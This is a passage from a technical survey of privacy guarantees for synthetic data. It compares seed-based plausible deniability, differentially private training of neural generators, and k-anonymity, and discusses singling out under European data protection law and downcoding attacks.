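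The privacy test protects only the seeds. A generator that ignores its seed always passes, because every real record is then equally likely to have produced any candidate. This is true even if the model has memorised someone, so the Naive Bayes generator that copies its one patient with a rare disease would pass with k equal to the size of the file. The people whose records trained the model therefore need separate protection.

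Bindschaedler and colleagues provided it by splitting their data. They started with the 3.1 million records in the US Census Bureau's 2013 American Community Survey and removed those with missing or invalid values, which left about 1.5 million. Each record had 11 attributes: age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, household relationship, race, sex, weekly working hours, region of birth, and whether income exceeded $50,000. These attributes allow more than half a trillion combinations, and about two thirds of the remaining records were unique.

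About 735,000 records served only as seeds. Two other sets of about 280,000 each trained a Bayesian network, a model in which each attribute depends on a few others, called its parents. The first set was used to choose each attribute's parents. The data holder used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is, to measure how strongly attributes were related, and added Laplace noise to every entropy value. The second set supplied the counts used to calculate the network's probabilities, such as how many people in each occupation have each level of education, also with Laplace noise added. Because the sets don't overlap, each person affects only one stage, and the whole network had ε = 1 and a δ of at most about one in a billion.

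To make a synthetic record, the generator copies some values from the seed and draws the other ω from the network. With ω = 11, every value is new, so the seed has no effect. With ω = 5, the synthetic record keeps six of the seed's values.

In this design, each new value depends only on the copied values and on other new values. All seeds that share the copied values are equally likely to produce the candidate, and no other seed can produce it. For a fixed ω, the test therefore counts the seed records with the same copied values, whatever the value of γ. This is the row count of k-anonymity, applied to the real file instead of the released one. Without noise on the threshold, it limits an intruder's confidence about the seed to at most 1/k.

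### How many candidates pass, and which ones fail

The share of candidates that pass falls as k rises and as the generator copies more values. At k = 100, more than half still passed when ω varied at random between 5 and 11, though this includes candidates with ω = 11, which always pass. The test checked at most 100,000 seed records per candidate, so passing at k = 100 required at least about one person in 1,000 to share the copied values.

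Generating records was also fast, because the data holder can test each candidate independently and so can run the tests in parallel. With 12 parallel processes, the tool produced more than a million synthetic records in under an hour.

Candidates with unusual combinations of values are more likely to fail the test. If only 40 people in the seed file share the copied values, candidates generated from their records almost never pass at k = 50. The release therefore under-represents unusual combinations, and more so when the generator copies more values. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that the test does not greatly reduce utility, but they measured utility by averages over the whole population, which small groups barely affect.

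### Where the accuracy went

To measure utility, they trained classifiers on synthetic records to predict whether a real person earns more than $50,000. They compared the results with those from training on real records and on *marginals*, records in which each attribute is drawn independently of the others. They also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell real records from artificial ones. Guessing would score 50% on that test, and a lower score means more realistic records. The main settings were k = 50, γ = 4 and ε₀ = 1.

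| Data | Income accuracy, random forest | Income accuracy, AdaBoost | Told apart from real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80.4% | 79.3% | 50% |
| Synthetic, ω = 11 | 75.3% | 78.0% | 62.3% |
| Synthetic, ω = 9 | 75.2% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Synthetic, ω from 5 to 11 | 75.2% | 78.1% | 61.4% |
| Independent marginals | 63.8% | 69.2% | 79.8% |

Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from the model. At ω = 11 the test rejects nothing, but the random forest is already 5.1 percentage points less accurate than with real data. Using seeds and the test at ω = 9 lowers the random forest's accuracy by only another 0.1 points. It lowers the accuracy of AdaBoost, which also combines simple classifiers, by another 0.5 points.

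The noise in the network probably accounts for little of the loss. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared networks with no noise, ε = 1 and ε = 0.1 by having each predict one attribute of a real record from the rest. All three improved on the marginals by similar amounts, although noise sometimes changed which attributes became parents, which altered the results for race and region of birth. This comparison is only indirect, because they did not train income classifiers on records from the noiseless network. The noise on each count is also relatively small with hundreds of thousands of training records, but it would not be with a small hospital file.

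The synthetic data compared well with private training methods designed for a single task. At an ε of 1, logistic regression was 77.6% accurate when trained on synthetic records with ω = 11, and 76.3% accurate when trained on real data with the better of two established private methods. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, was less accurate with synthetic data (77.2%) than with private training (78.2%). The comparison is fair only at ω = 11, because the other settings produce records that depend on their seeds. Each of those records adds 1.13 to ε, so a classifier trained on 100,000 of them has a total ε of about 113,000, which is too large to be a useful privacy guarantee.

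The experiment also gives a data holder little reason to use seeds. Synthetic records that copied real values were no better for predicting income than records drawn entirely from the network, and about as easy to tell apart from real ones, even though copying should make records more accurate and realistic. For this file, drawing every value from the network would have given the same utility without the test or the extra privacy loss per record. The distinguishing test is not evidence of privacy, since an exact copy of a real record would be impossible to tell apart from the original.

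### Later work

Seeds may be more useful for data that are harder to model. Bindschaedler's doctoral thesis, *Privacy-preserving seedbased data synthesis* (2018), applies the approach to location traces, medical data and face images as well as census records, using five generative models. It presents two privacy tests that provably give DP and reports highly realistic records "for conservative parameters".

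Ma and colleagues combine the mechanism with noisy counts and calibrate the noise using the bound on entropy that Bindschaedler and colleagues proved for their network. In their tests on public datasets, membership inference and linkage attacks came closer to random guessing as ε fell.

*"Minus-One" Data Prediction Generates Synthetic Census Data with Good Crosstabulation Fidelity* (2024) uses plausible deniability as a heuristic measure and offers no rigorous guarantee. Its generator makes one synthetic row from each real one, predicting every answer from the same person's other answers. The best model reproduced counts defined by two answers with a median error of about 5%. Keeping each true answer with probability 1/2 reduced the error to about 2%, with some loss of privacy.

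Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data*, observe that plausible deniability has "gained little traction in practice". They mainly criticize it for applying only to generators that use seeds, which excludes most kinds, including the usual neural ones.

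## Where can noise go in a neural generator, and does it guarantee a k?

Most neural generators fit a neural network to all the real records instead of starting from a seed. The network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A data holder can add noise for privacy in four places: the training records, the training steps, the model's internal code for each record, and the finished synthetic rows. Noise in the training steps can give differential privacy (DP) for everything the model later produces, but it doesn't give a k.

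### The random input is not privacy noise

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into records, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those records from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator does badly. An *autoencoder* has an encoder, which compresses each record into a short list of numbers called its *latent code*, and a decoder, which turns codes back into records. A *diffusion model* learns to estimate the noise in real records that have had varying amounts of Gaussian noise added. To generate a record, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

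All these models generate records from random numbers, but this randomness does not protect anyone, because it only selects among the records that the weights make possible, and the weights are learned from the real data. Suppose a generator has memorised 1,000 patients and returns one of them at random. It outputs Ann's exact record with probability 1/1,000 if she was in the training data and probability zero if she wasn't, so the DP inequality fails for every ε.

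The noise in diffusion training doesn't help either. A noisy version of a record x is √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise, where a runs from almost 1 down to almost 0. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover x, and the network learns to estimate the noise. A network that estimated the noise as well as possible on its training records, and learned nothing more general, would reproduce those records.

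In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models*, Zhu, Pérez and colleagues (2024) ran membership inference attacks on five generators without privacy protection. They scored the attacks from 0 (guessing) to 100 (certainty). The diffusion model TabDDPM produced the best data, but attacks on it scored 46, 89, 94 and 94 on the four datasets. No attack on a GAN scored above 49.

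### Noise in the gradients

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of records and computes a *gradient* for each one, which is the change in the weights that would most quickly improve the model's fit to that record. It then moves the weights along the average gradient. *Differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD) modifies each step as follows:

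1. Put each record in the batch at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

The limit prevents any one person from moving the sum of the gradients by more than C, so the data holder knows how much noise is enough to hide one person. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 500, one person changes the average gradient by at most 0.002, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.002.

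Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, because Ann is usually not in the batch. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (Li, Qardaji and Su, 2011) shows that sampling each record with probability β reduces ε to ln(1 + β(e^ε − 1)) and multiplies δ by β. If β is 1%, a step with ε = 1 for the batch has an ε of about 0.017 for the whole file.

Training takes thousands of steps, so the privacy losses still add up. *Tabular Data Synthesis with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes the *moments accountant*, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss at every step and gives a lower total than the usual composition rules. Once training ends, anything computed from the weights alone keeps the same ε and δ. A data holder can therefore draw a million synthetic records with no further privacy loss, whereas with seeds every released record adds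 to the total.

In a GAN, only the discriminator receives real records, so DPGAN adds noise only to the discriminator's gradients. GS-WGAN instead adds noise to the gradients that pass from the discriminator to the generator.

### DP-TLDM

Zhu and colleagues also built a private generator, DP-TLDM. They train an autoencoder with noisy gradients, then train a diffusion model on its latent codes without adding noise to the gradients. The decoder turns new codes from the diffusion model into synthetic records.

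They state the privacy level as a *separation* instead of an ε. An intruder trying to tell whether Ann was in the training data can wrongly say yes or wrongly say no. Random guessing makes both error rates 50%. At a separation of 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, no attack can bring both below about 43%. The standard conversion gives ε ≈ 1.4 at δ = 1/100,000.

Each cell in the table gives two scores out of 100 for the same design, first without noise and then with noise at a separation of 0.1.

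| Dataset | Records | Resemblance | Predictive utility | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 5,000 | 96 → 63 | 100 → 63 | 43 → 6 |
| Housing | 20,640 | 98 → 86 | 85 → 30 | 97 → 10 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 95 → 77 | 100 → 58 | 80 → 14 |
| Cardio | 70,000 | 100 → 86 | 100 → 91 | 97 → 15 |

Resemblance compares distributions and correlations. Predictive utility compares models trained on synthetic data with models trained on real data and takes the 90th percentile over columns. It therefore mostly reflects the columns that are easiest to predict, and the losses on the others may be larger. DP-TLDM did better than a GAN and TabDDPM with noisy gradients at the same separation. The predictive utility of those two models ranged from 8 to 71, and a classifier could easily tell their records from real ones.

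However, the privacy guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove for the autoencoder does not extend to the synthetic records. They argue that the diffusion model needs no noise because it only processes the output of a private autoencoder. But in their algorithm, the encoder turns the real records into codes a second time, and the diffusion model trains on those codes. For example, an autoencoder trained entirely on public data would reveal nothing about the patients, but a diffusion model trained on the patients' codes could still memorise every code.

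The autoencoder's own guarantee is also weaker than stated. Zhu and colleagues clip the batch's average gradient to length C instead of clipping each person's gradient. One record with an extreme gradient can then reverse the average's direction and change the clipped result by up to 2C. They scale the noise for a change of only C, so it is half of what the stated separation requires.

If the guarantee did cover the whole model, no membership attack could be expected to score above about 14. The measured scores were 14.3 on Adult and 15.2 on Cardio. The excess could easily be chance, especially as Zhu and colleagues report the most successful of five attacks. The large drop from 80 and 97 is good evidence that the design resists these five attacks, but it does not limit how well other attacks could score.

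### Noise in the latent code

DP-TLDM uses a *variational* autoencoder, which already adds Gaussian noise to each code. The encoder gives every record a mean and a variance, and the code is a random draw from that distribution. Training sets the variance by balancing accurate reconstruction against a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, without any privacy target. If Ann's code has a mean of 2, Bea's has a mean of −1 and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise will practically never make one look like the other. Any protection from this noise is therefore only empirical.

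A guarantee of k can be proved in principle if the data holder fixes the encoder and decoder without using the real records, limits every code to a known range, and adds noise to each code scaled to that range. Each noisy code is then a randomised record, so the formula linking k and ε for record-wise noise applies. With 10,000 people, k = 10 requires an ε of about 3.5. If a code consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, Laplace noise at that ε has a standard deviation of about 6.5 in each number, so the decoder would receive almost pure noise.

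Proving a k is easier if you group codes than if you add noise to them. Garg (2025), in *Bridging AI and Privacy*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, compresses records with many attributes into short codes and then microaggregates the codes in groups of at least k. The table of codes is k-anonymous by construction, but it has the usual weaknesses of exact group averages. At k = 10, classifiers trained on the codes of 800 genetic records with 20,531 attributes were 99% accurate, compared with 90% when Garg microaggregated the original attributes. On the Adult census file, which has only 14 attributes, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Garg concludes that the method needs data whose many attributes vary in only a few ways.

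### Noise in the training records or the finished rows

If a data holder randomises every training record, for instance with PRAM, any generator trained on the result keeps the ε of the randomisation. This guarantee is the simplest of the four to prove, but PRAM greatly reduces accuracy.

Adding noise to the finished rows is worse still. Nobody has a useful limit on how much one person can change what an ordinary neural generator produces, so a provable method has to assume that any row could be an exact copy of Ann's record and add enough noise to cover the full range of every attribute. Since Ann's record may have influenced every row, the losses also add up from row to row, as they do for records made from seeds. A smaller amount of noise can defeat a particular attack, as Ganev and colleagues found for the reconstruction of SMOTE records, but it doesn't limit what other attacks can achieve.

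### Why one ε does not give each synthetic record a k

We can calculate k for record-wise noise with a formula because each released row comes from one of n people. A row from a trained model doesn't come from one person, and the model's ε is the same for every row. At ε = 1, one synthetic row may resemble 5,000 real people and the next may happen to match only Ann. Counting similar people would give k = 5,000 for the first row and k = 1 for the second.

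It is possible to derive a k from ε by asking a different question. Suppose an intruder knows everyone in the training data except one person, and has m equally plausible candidates for that last place. Replacing one candidate with another means removing one record and adding one, so the release can be at most e^(2ε) times as likely with Ann as with Bea. The intruder's confidence in any candidate is then at most 1/k, where

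k = 1 + (m − 1)e^(−2ε).

With ε = 1, k is about 14 for 100 candidates but only 1.14 for two. The formula has the same form as the one for record-wise noise, but here m is the length of the intruder's list, which the data holder doesn't know. The result also applies only to who was in the training data, not to whom a particular synthetic record resembles.

### From k to ε by random sampling

Conversely, Li, Qardaji and Su prove that k-anonymisation can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP if the data holder takes four steps. The data holder first draws a random sample, including each record independently with probability β, and keeps secret which records are in it. The next steps are to treat every column as a quasi-identifier and to generalise the values by rules fixed without looking at the data, such as ten-year age bands. Finally, the data holder deletes all rows whose combination of values occurs in fewer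 than k rows.

Most k-anonymisation methods break the third condition because they choose ranges that fit the data. Li, Qardaji and Su give the example of a town where only one person is worth more than $10 million. If a 20-anonymous table contains a group with a net worth of $900,000 to $35 million, readers can tell that this person is in the file and is worth $35 million, despite the other 19 rows in the group.

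Sampling is essential too. Without it, Ann's presence changes the number of rows in her group from 25 to 26 with certainty, and DP fails for every δ below 1. With sampling, the count is random. Suppose that n people, including Ann, share a combination of values and j of them are in the sample. This count is

(1 − β)n/(n − j)

times as likely with Ann in the file as without her. The ratio exceeds e^ε only if the share of the group in the sample, j/n, is greater than

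γ = 1 − (1 − β)/e^ε.

For β = 0.2 and ε = 1, γ is about 71%. A group of 28 people usually has five or six members in the sample, so at k = 20 the data holder deletes it. The release reveals too much about this group only if at least 20 of the 28 are in the sample, which has a probability of about 6 in a billion. Smaller groups are even less likely to reach 20 rows, and larger groups are less likely to have 71% of their members in the sample. The worst case is therefore δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹. In general,

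δ = max Pr[more than γn of n people are in the sample],

where the maximum is over all n from k/γ − 1, rounded up. The theorem also requires ε to be at least −ln(1 − β), or 0.22 in this example.

A small k gives much less protection. With the same β and ε, the formula gives a δ of about 5 in 100,000 for k = 10 but almost 1 in 200 for k = 5, which is far too large for a file of thousands of people.

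The method discards most of the data. At β = 0.2 and k = 20, a combination needs about 100 people in the full file to have a roughly even chance of appearing in the release. This is hard to meet when every column counts as a quasi-identifier. The data holder can instead choose the generalisation with a differentially private method and add its ε to the total. This may preserve more detail, but it doesn't change the minimum of k rows.

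The guarantee also depends on keeping the sample secret. A second release computed from the same sample can break the guarantee, even if that release satisfies DP on its own, because it may remove the uncertainty that protected the first release. Li, Qardaji and Su therefore recommend drawing a new sample for each release.

### Adding noise within k-anonymous groups

In *(k, ε)-Anonymity*, Holohan, Antonatos and colleagues (2017) use k-anonymity for some quasi-identifiers and noise for the rest. They first k-anonymise attributes such as sex, birth year and postcode. Within each group, they add Laplace noise to a numerical attribute such as height, with a scale equal to the group's range divided by ε. Finally, they shuffle the rows. If the heights in a group run from 160 to 170 cm and ε is 2, the average error is 5 cm. If heights in the whole file ran from 150 to 190 cm, noise scaled to that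 range with the same ε would give an average error of 20 cm.

Like the noise of Chawla and colleagues, this noise depends on other people's records, so it doesn't satisfy DP. Holohan and colleagues acknowledge that they only take inspiration from DP. They describe the protection as at least as strong as that of either model alone, but the effective k can be lower than under k-anonymity alone. Suppose that nine people in a group of ten are 160 cm tall, the tenth is 170 cm, and ε is 2. In the worst case, an intruder who knows all the heights can be 86% sure which row belongs to the tall person, so the effective k is 1.2 instead of 10.

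In tests on the Adult file and two voter lists, Holohan and colleagues added artificial heights or weights and matched each noisy value to the closest real one in its group. With moderate settings, fewer than 5% of the matches were correct. In some cases, however, the success rate exceeded 1/k, which they explain by the extra attribute. An ε of 8 or 16 kept the average error in height or weight below 5%, but an ε that high allows very large changes in probability.

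They also propose removing a row if fewer than k real records in the group lie in the range where the true value probably falls, unless none do. At 99% confidence and a small ε, this removed fewer than 2% of the rows. The count treats every real record in the range as equally plausible, although some fit the noisy value much better than others.

Garg samples records with probability β, microaggregates them in groups of at least k, and adds Laplace noise to the group averages. Soria Comas had already pointed out that microaggregation reduces the noise needed for DP. Garg presents a proof that the output satisfies both k-anonymity and DP with a total ε of βε₀, where ε₀ is the privacy loss of the noisy averages.

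The proof of differential privacy has two gaps. It treats the groups as fixed, although changing one record can change the membership of many groups. It also overstates the benefit of sampling. With ε₀ = 5 and β = 0.2, Garg's rule gives a total ε of 1, but the formula of Li, Qardaji and Su gives 3.4.

### Anonymising the data before training

A data holder can also k-anonymise the real table and train a generator on the result, so the generator never receives the original records. *Synthetic Tabular Data at the Intersection of AI and Privacy* (Plasencia Palacios, doctoral thesis, University of Trieste, 2024/25) tests such a pipeline. The pipeline k-anonymises the data with k from 5 to 50, requires at least two sensitive values in each group, and takes a random sample. It then replaces ranges with specific values, so that users get an age instead of an age band, and trains a GAN, a diffusion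 model or a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models).

A generator trained on an anonymised table keeps some of the table's protection. If the table shows only that someone is between 20 and 29, a generator trained on that table alone can't reveal that the person is 23. But the output isn't guaranteed to be k-anonymous, because the generator can produce new combinations of age band and postcode that occur only once. Columns the data holder did not list as quasi-identifiers also keep their exact values. If one patient in a group of five has a hospital bill of $83,417, the generator may memorise that amount and release it with the patient's diagnosis, and anyone who has seen the bill could recognise the patient.

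The step that restores specific values can also undo the protection. Plasencia Palacios compares three ways to restore them. The first gives everyone in a range the same value, such as 25 for ages 20 to 29. The second draws a random value from the range. The third draws from the real ages in the group, so if these are 21, 21, 22, 23 and 28, the row gets an age of 21 with probability 2/5. This third method can recreate somebody's actual row because it uses the original data again, as DP-TLDM does when it encodes the real records a second time.

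The preliminary results, from the Adult file only, are consistent with this concern. With the first two options, the pipeline had lower privacy risk and lower utility than a generator trained directly on the real data. With the third, it had higher risk and lower utility. Averaged over all settings, anonymisation caused most of the loss of utility and the generator caused little. The risk of singling out fell at both stages and reached 0 after the second, but the scale was adjusted so that 0 is the lowest value observed, which need not mean zero risk.

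Varying k from 5 to 50 made no significant difference to the results. Plasencia Palacios suggests that the later steps matter more than k, but the attacks may also have been too weak to detect a difference. A test of whether an intruder could link two parts of a person's record scored 0 even on the real data. Privacy improved and utility worsened as the sampling rate rose from 10% to 100%, which is puzzling because a higher rate should make it easier to tell who was in the data.

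The thesis says the synthetic data inherit the formal guarantees of the anonymised input, but its conclusion leaves a proof to future work. The theorem of Li, Qardaji and Su does not apply, because the software chooses the generalisation based on the data and the sampling comes afterwards. To use the theorem, a data holder would have to sample first, meet the other three conditions, and never return to the real records. A generator trained on the resulting table would inherit its ε and δ, but the k would still describe the table and not the synthetic records.

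## Does hiding among k prevent singling out?

Hiding among k does not prevent singling out. Even if no one can link a person to a row with probability above 1/k, an intruder may still be able to use the release to write a description that fits one person in the file and almost nobody else in the world. European law treats singling out as a way of identifying people, so a data holder who has proved that a release hides each person among k cannot assume that it is anonymous. Differential privacy (DP) limits an intruder's ability to write such descriptions, by an amount that depends on ε.

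### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. It mentions singling out only once, in an explanatory note, as a means of identification that counts if somebody is reasonably likely to use it. In 2014 an advisory body of European regulators named singling out, linkability and inference as the three risks that anonymisation has to address. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) reports that this body decided singling out was no longer a risk with k-anonymity, but said only that it "may not" be a risk with DP.

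The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced that body, adopted new draft guidance in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn the three risks into criteria:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the release belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset, either with certainty or with high likelihood, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) summarises it.
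- No Inference: nobody can use the release to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect that person's rights and interests, unless general knowledge or facts about the population would support the same conclusion.

A release that meets all three is anonymous. One that fails needs further analysis, because a unique record does not always single somebody out. Singling out means using attributes, which need not include a name, to distinguish someone from everybody else in a group, which makes it possible to treat that person differently. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes an example from the draft, a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the answers points to a particular person.

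The likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for every person in the file, so an average k across the file is not enough. The likelihood also depends on who holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The ruling is little help to a data holder who publishes a file, because the file's readers may include investigative journalists and criminals.

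The rules may still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. Separately, the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data to reflect its reading of the ruling, and the regulators have objected that the proposal goes further than the court did. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition, but they still have to negotiate the final text.

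No Record Isolation is hard to apply to synthetic data, because a unique synthetic row may not relate to anyone. The EDPB discusses synthetic data under No Inference instead. An intruder might search the data using what they already know about Ann and learn something new about her. To decide whether this counts, the data holder can produce a second release without Ann's record. If the inference works equally well on both releases, it comes from facts about the population and does not count against the data holder. DP is based on the same comparison.

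### A description that fits only one person

Cohen and Nissim turned singling out into a mathematical test. The data holder has n records, drawn independently from some population, and publishes the output of a mechanism. The attacker knows only this output and the population's statistics, and writes a *predicate*, a description that any record either fits or doesn't, such as "born on 15 March". The predicate *isolates* someone if it fits exactly one of the n original records. Because the predicate is checked against the original records, the test works for synthetic rows, averages or any other output.

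Isolation alone proves nothing, because an attacker can achieve it without seeing the release. If a description fits a random person with probability w, it isolates someone in the file with probability

n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1).

If a description fits a random person with probability w, the chance that it fits exactly one person in a file of n people is highest when w = 1/n. That chance is about 37% unless the file is tiny. For example, in a file of 365 random Americans, "born on 15 March" fits one person on average and exactly one person about 37% of the time.

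Rare descriptions are much less likely to isolate someone by luck. In a file of 1,000 people, a description that fits one person in five billion does so only once in five million attempts. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time with such descriptions must have learned something from the release. Rare descriptions are also the dangerous ones, because they probably fit nobody else in the population, so the attacker can use them to recognise the person outside the file.

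For this reason, Cohen and Nissim compare an attacker's success rate with the rate expected by chance for equally rare descriptions. Under a flat limit of 37%, a mechanism could publish somebody's complete record 20% of the time and still pass. A mechanism is *secure against predicate singling out* if seeing its output gives any attacker at most a negligible advantage when using descriptions of negligible probability. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the number of records, n, grows. Cohen and Nissim regard this security as necessary for anonymity under the GDPR but not sufficient, because the definition assumes independent records and an attacker without background knowledge.

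### Why k-anonymity fails

A k-anonymous table gives an attacker most of a description rare enough to single someone out. Suppose a data holder has a file of 1,000 people with many attributes and releases it in groups of five, with ranges as narrow as possible. One group contains women born in 1964 who live in a certain postcode, earn between 41,000 and 43,000, and match on many other attributes. A random person has a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting this description, but the table shows that exactly five people in the file fit it.

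The attacker then adds a condition about something the release hides, such as a birthday between 1 January and 14 March. Each of the five women meets it with probability 1/5, so the full description fits exactly one of them with probability 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or 41%. A description this rare would isolate someone by chance once in five million attempts. A larger k hardly helps, because the success rate never falls below about 37%. The attack works even if the data holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. It requires only a reasonably varied population and groups that are not too large.

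Cohen and Nissim conclude that the 2014 opinion was wrong about k-anonymity, but the attacker in this example cannot tell whether the description worked. In one case in the EDPB's draft, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right, with no way of knowing whose. The draft does not count this as a violation. A regulator could dismiss the 41% attack on similar grounds, although the draft sets no numerical threshold for confidence.

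### Why differential privacy passes

Cohen and Nissim treat predicate singling out as a form of overfitting and use this to prove that DP prevents it. A description that is rare in the population but fits someone in the file is overfitted to the file, and DP limits how much any output can overfit.

A short calculation gives a concrete bound. Suppose the data holder runs the mechanism without Ann's record. The attacker's description then has no connection with Ann and fits her with probability at most w. Restoring her record can raise this to at most e^ε × w + δ. Adding up the probabilities for all n people, the attacker isolates someone with probability at most

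n × (e^ε × w + δ).

The table shows this limit for 1,000 people with δ = 0.

| ε | Description fits one person in 5 billion | Description fits one person in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 370 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 6.7 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 45 million |
| 20 | no limit | 1 in 2,100 |

At ε = 1, an attacker who has the release is at most 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one relying on luck. Formally, any fixed ε passes the test if δ is negligible, because the test concerns descriptions that become rarer as the file grows. But in a real file, both parameters matter. With 5,000 people and δ = 1/100,000, the δ term alone allows a 5% chance of isolating someone.

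### Undoing generalisation

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) presents a stronger attack, which recovers some of the detail that generalisation removed. It works on *minimal* generalisations, in which the data holder cannot restore any detail without breaking k-anonymity.

| Private record | Released record |
|---|---|
| old, rich | old, hidden |
| not old, not rich | not old, not rich |
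| old, not rich | old, hidden |
| not old, not rich | not old, not rich |

The release is 2-anonymous and minimal. If both or neither of the old people had been rich, their records would have matched without hiding anything. A reader who knows the method is minimal can therefore conclude that exactly one of them is rich. This recovers the whole private table, apart from the order of the rows.

Cohen calls this *downcoding* and proves that, for some populations and some schemes of generalisation, every minimal method is vulnerable to it. The attacker has to know the population's statistics and the scheme, which readers also need to interpret the table. Treating all columns as quasi-identifiers does not prevent the attack, and l-diversity and t-closeness do not help because they then reduce to k-anonymity.

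The main theorem uses a fairly natural population of clusters of similar people, in which about one person in ten varies much more than the rest. For each attribute, the scheme divides a cluster's range into a middle part and an outer part. Typical members almost always fall in the middle, but variable ones only half the time. Suppose k = 10 and a cluster has nine typical members and one variable member, Ann. All ten rows have to match, so a minimal method releases the middle part for each attribute where Ann falls in the middle, and the whole range for the others. The pattern of narrow and wide ranges shows which part Ann falls in on every attribute. With 50 attributes, a random person would match this pattern with probability below one in 10¹⁵.

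This answers the objection about lucky guesses. In a typical file from such a population, the attacker obtains many descriptions at once, each of which isolates someone. The EDPB's draft also says that inferences can use information about the anonymisation process, as downcoding does.

Cohen proved that downcoding can happen, but did not test it on actual anonymisation software and knew of no package that guarantees minimal output. The paper's practical attack used ordinary linkage. Harvard and MIT had published a 5-anonymous file of 476,532 online students, which experts had prepared to comply with US privacy law. Cohen searched LinkedIn for 135 of the students and identified three, all of whom had failed to complete at least one course. Searching public profiles is much closer than downcoding to what European law calls "means reasonably likely to be used".

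### Does probabilistic k-anonymity escape?

Replying to Cohen in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Josep Domingo-Ferrer and David Sánchez argue that downcoding affects only reversible methods, which are rare in practice. Finding the least damaging generalisation is computationally hard, so data holders use shortcuts that generalise more than necessary. They often also withhold some values or replace values with group averages, and an attacker cannot reverse either step.

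This is probably right about most current software, but computational difficulty does not prevent the attack. Finding the best generalisation overall is hard, but downcoding needs only a locally minimal one, in which no single detail can be restored without breaking k-anonymity. Cohen notes that this is feasible to compute. A program that improved utility by restoring every detail removed unnecessarily would make its output vulnerable.

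Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also recommend probabilistic k-anonymity, which limits the probability of a correct link to 1/k. They claim that this definition rules out downcoding because any reversible method would violate it. The example of the four people contradicts this. A reader who has recovered the private table still cannot tell which of the two identical released rows belongs to the rich person. The probability of a correct link remains 1/2, so the release satisfies the definition for k = 2 despite the attack. The same holds whenever every column is a quasi-identifier, because the rows in each group are then exact copies. The definition limits only links, so it does not prevent downcoding, which reveals facts about people in the file without linking anyone to a row.

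The shuffle that Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez suggest to achieve probabilistic k-anonymity fails the singling-out test more directly, because it leaves the original quasi-identifier values in the release. If the shuffle keeps each person's combination of values together, an attacker can copy a rare combination from the release and isolate its owner with near certainty. Shuffling each attribute separately breaks up the combinations, but a single precise value, such as an exact hospital bill, can still isolate someone.

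How much harm this does depends on what the intruder learns. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that knowing someone is in a file matters only if it reveals something confidential, for example because everyone in the file has the same disease. That may be a reason to accept the shuffle for some files, but it is not evidence that the shuffle prevents singling out.

Pk-anonymity, the stronger limit on an intruder's confidence, does not prevent singling out if the released rows are copies of real ones. The earlier generator that only redraws real rows reaches k = n, but each rare record it releases still isolates a person.

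Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez have a stronger case when they say that DP with a large ε guarantees little. They note that DP's inventors consider an ε of up to 1 safe, while some deployments have used more than 50. At ε = 20, the bound calculated above gives no protection against a description that fits one person in five billion. It still gives some protection against a description that fits one in 10¹⁵, but only because the attacker starts with almost no knowledge of the person. An intruder who already knows most of Ann's attributes has little left to guess, and a large ε does not usefully limit the chance of guessing it correctly.

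### Which noise mechanisms inherit protection

A valid differential privacy (DP) proof limits predicate singling out by an amount that depends on ε and δ, but a mechanism with only a k-anonymity guarantee needs a separate proof of such a limit.

| Mechanism | What the data holder can prove | Limit on predicate singling out |
|---|---|---|
| Post-randomisation (PRAM) of every column | k and ε together | yes, from ε |
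| Noise sized to a record's neighbours | an average k, or isolation bounds in special cases | none in general |
| Drawing from exact group statistics | at most a minimum group size | none |
| Avatars and SMOTE | no limit on identification | none |
| Seeds with a fixed threshold | at least k possible sources | none |
| Seeds with a noisy threshold | ε and δ for each record | yes, but it weakens with every record |
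| Noisy gradients throughout training | ε and δ for the whole model | yes, for any number of records |
| Random sampling, fixed generalisation and at least k rows per group | k, ε and δ | yes, from ε and δ |

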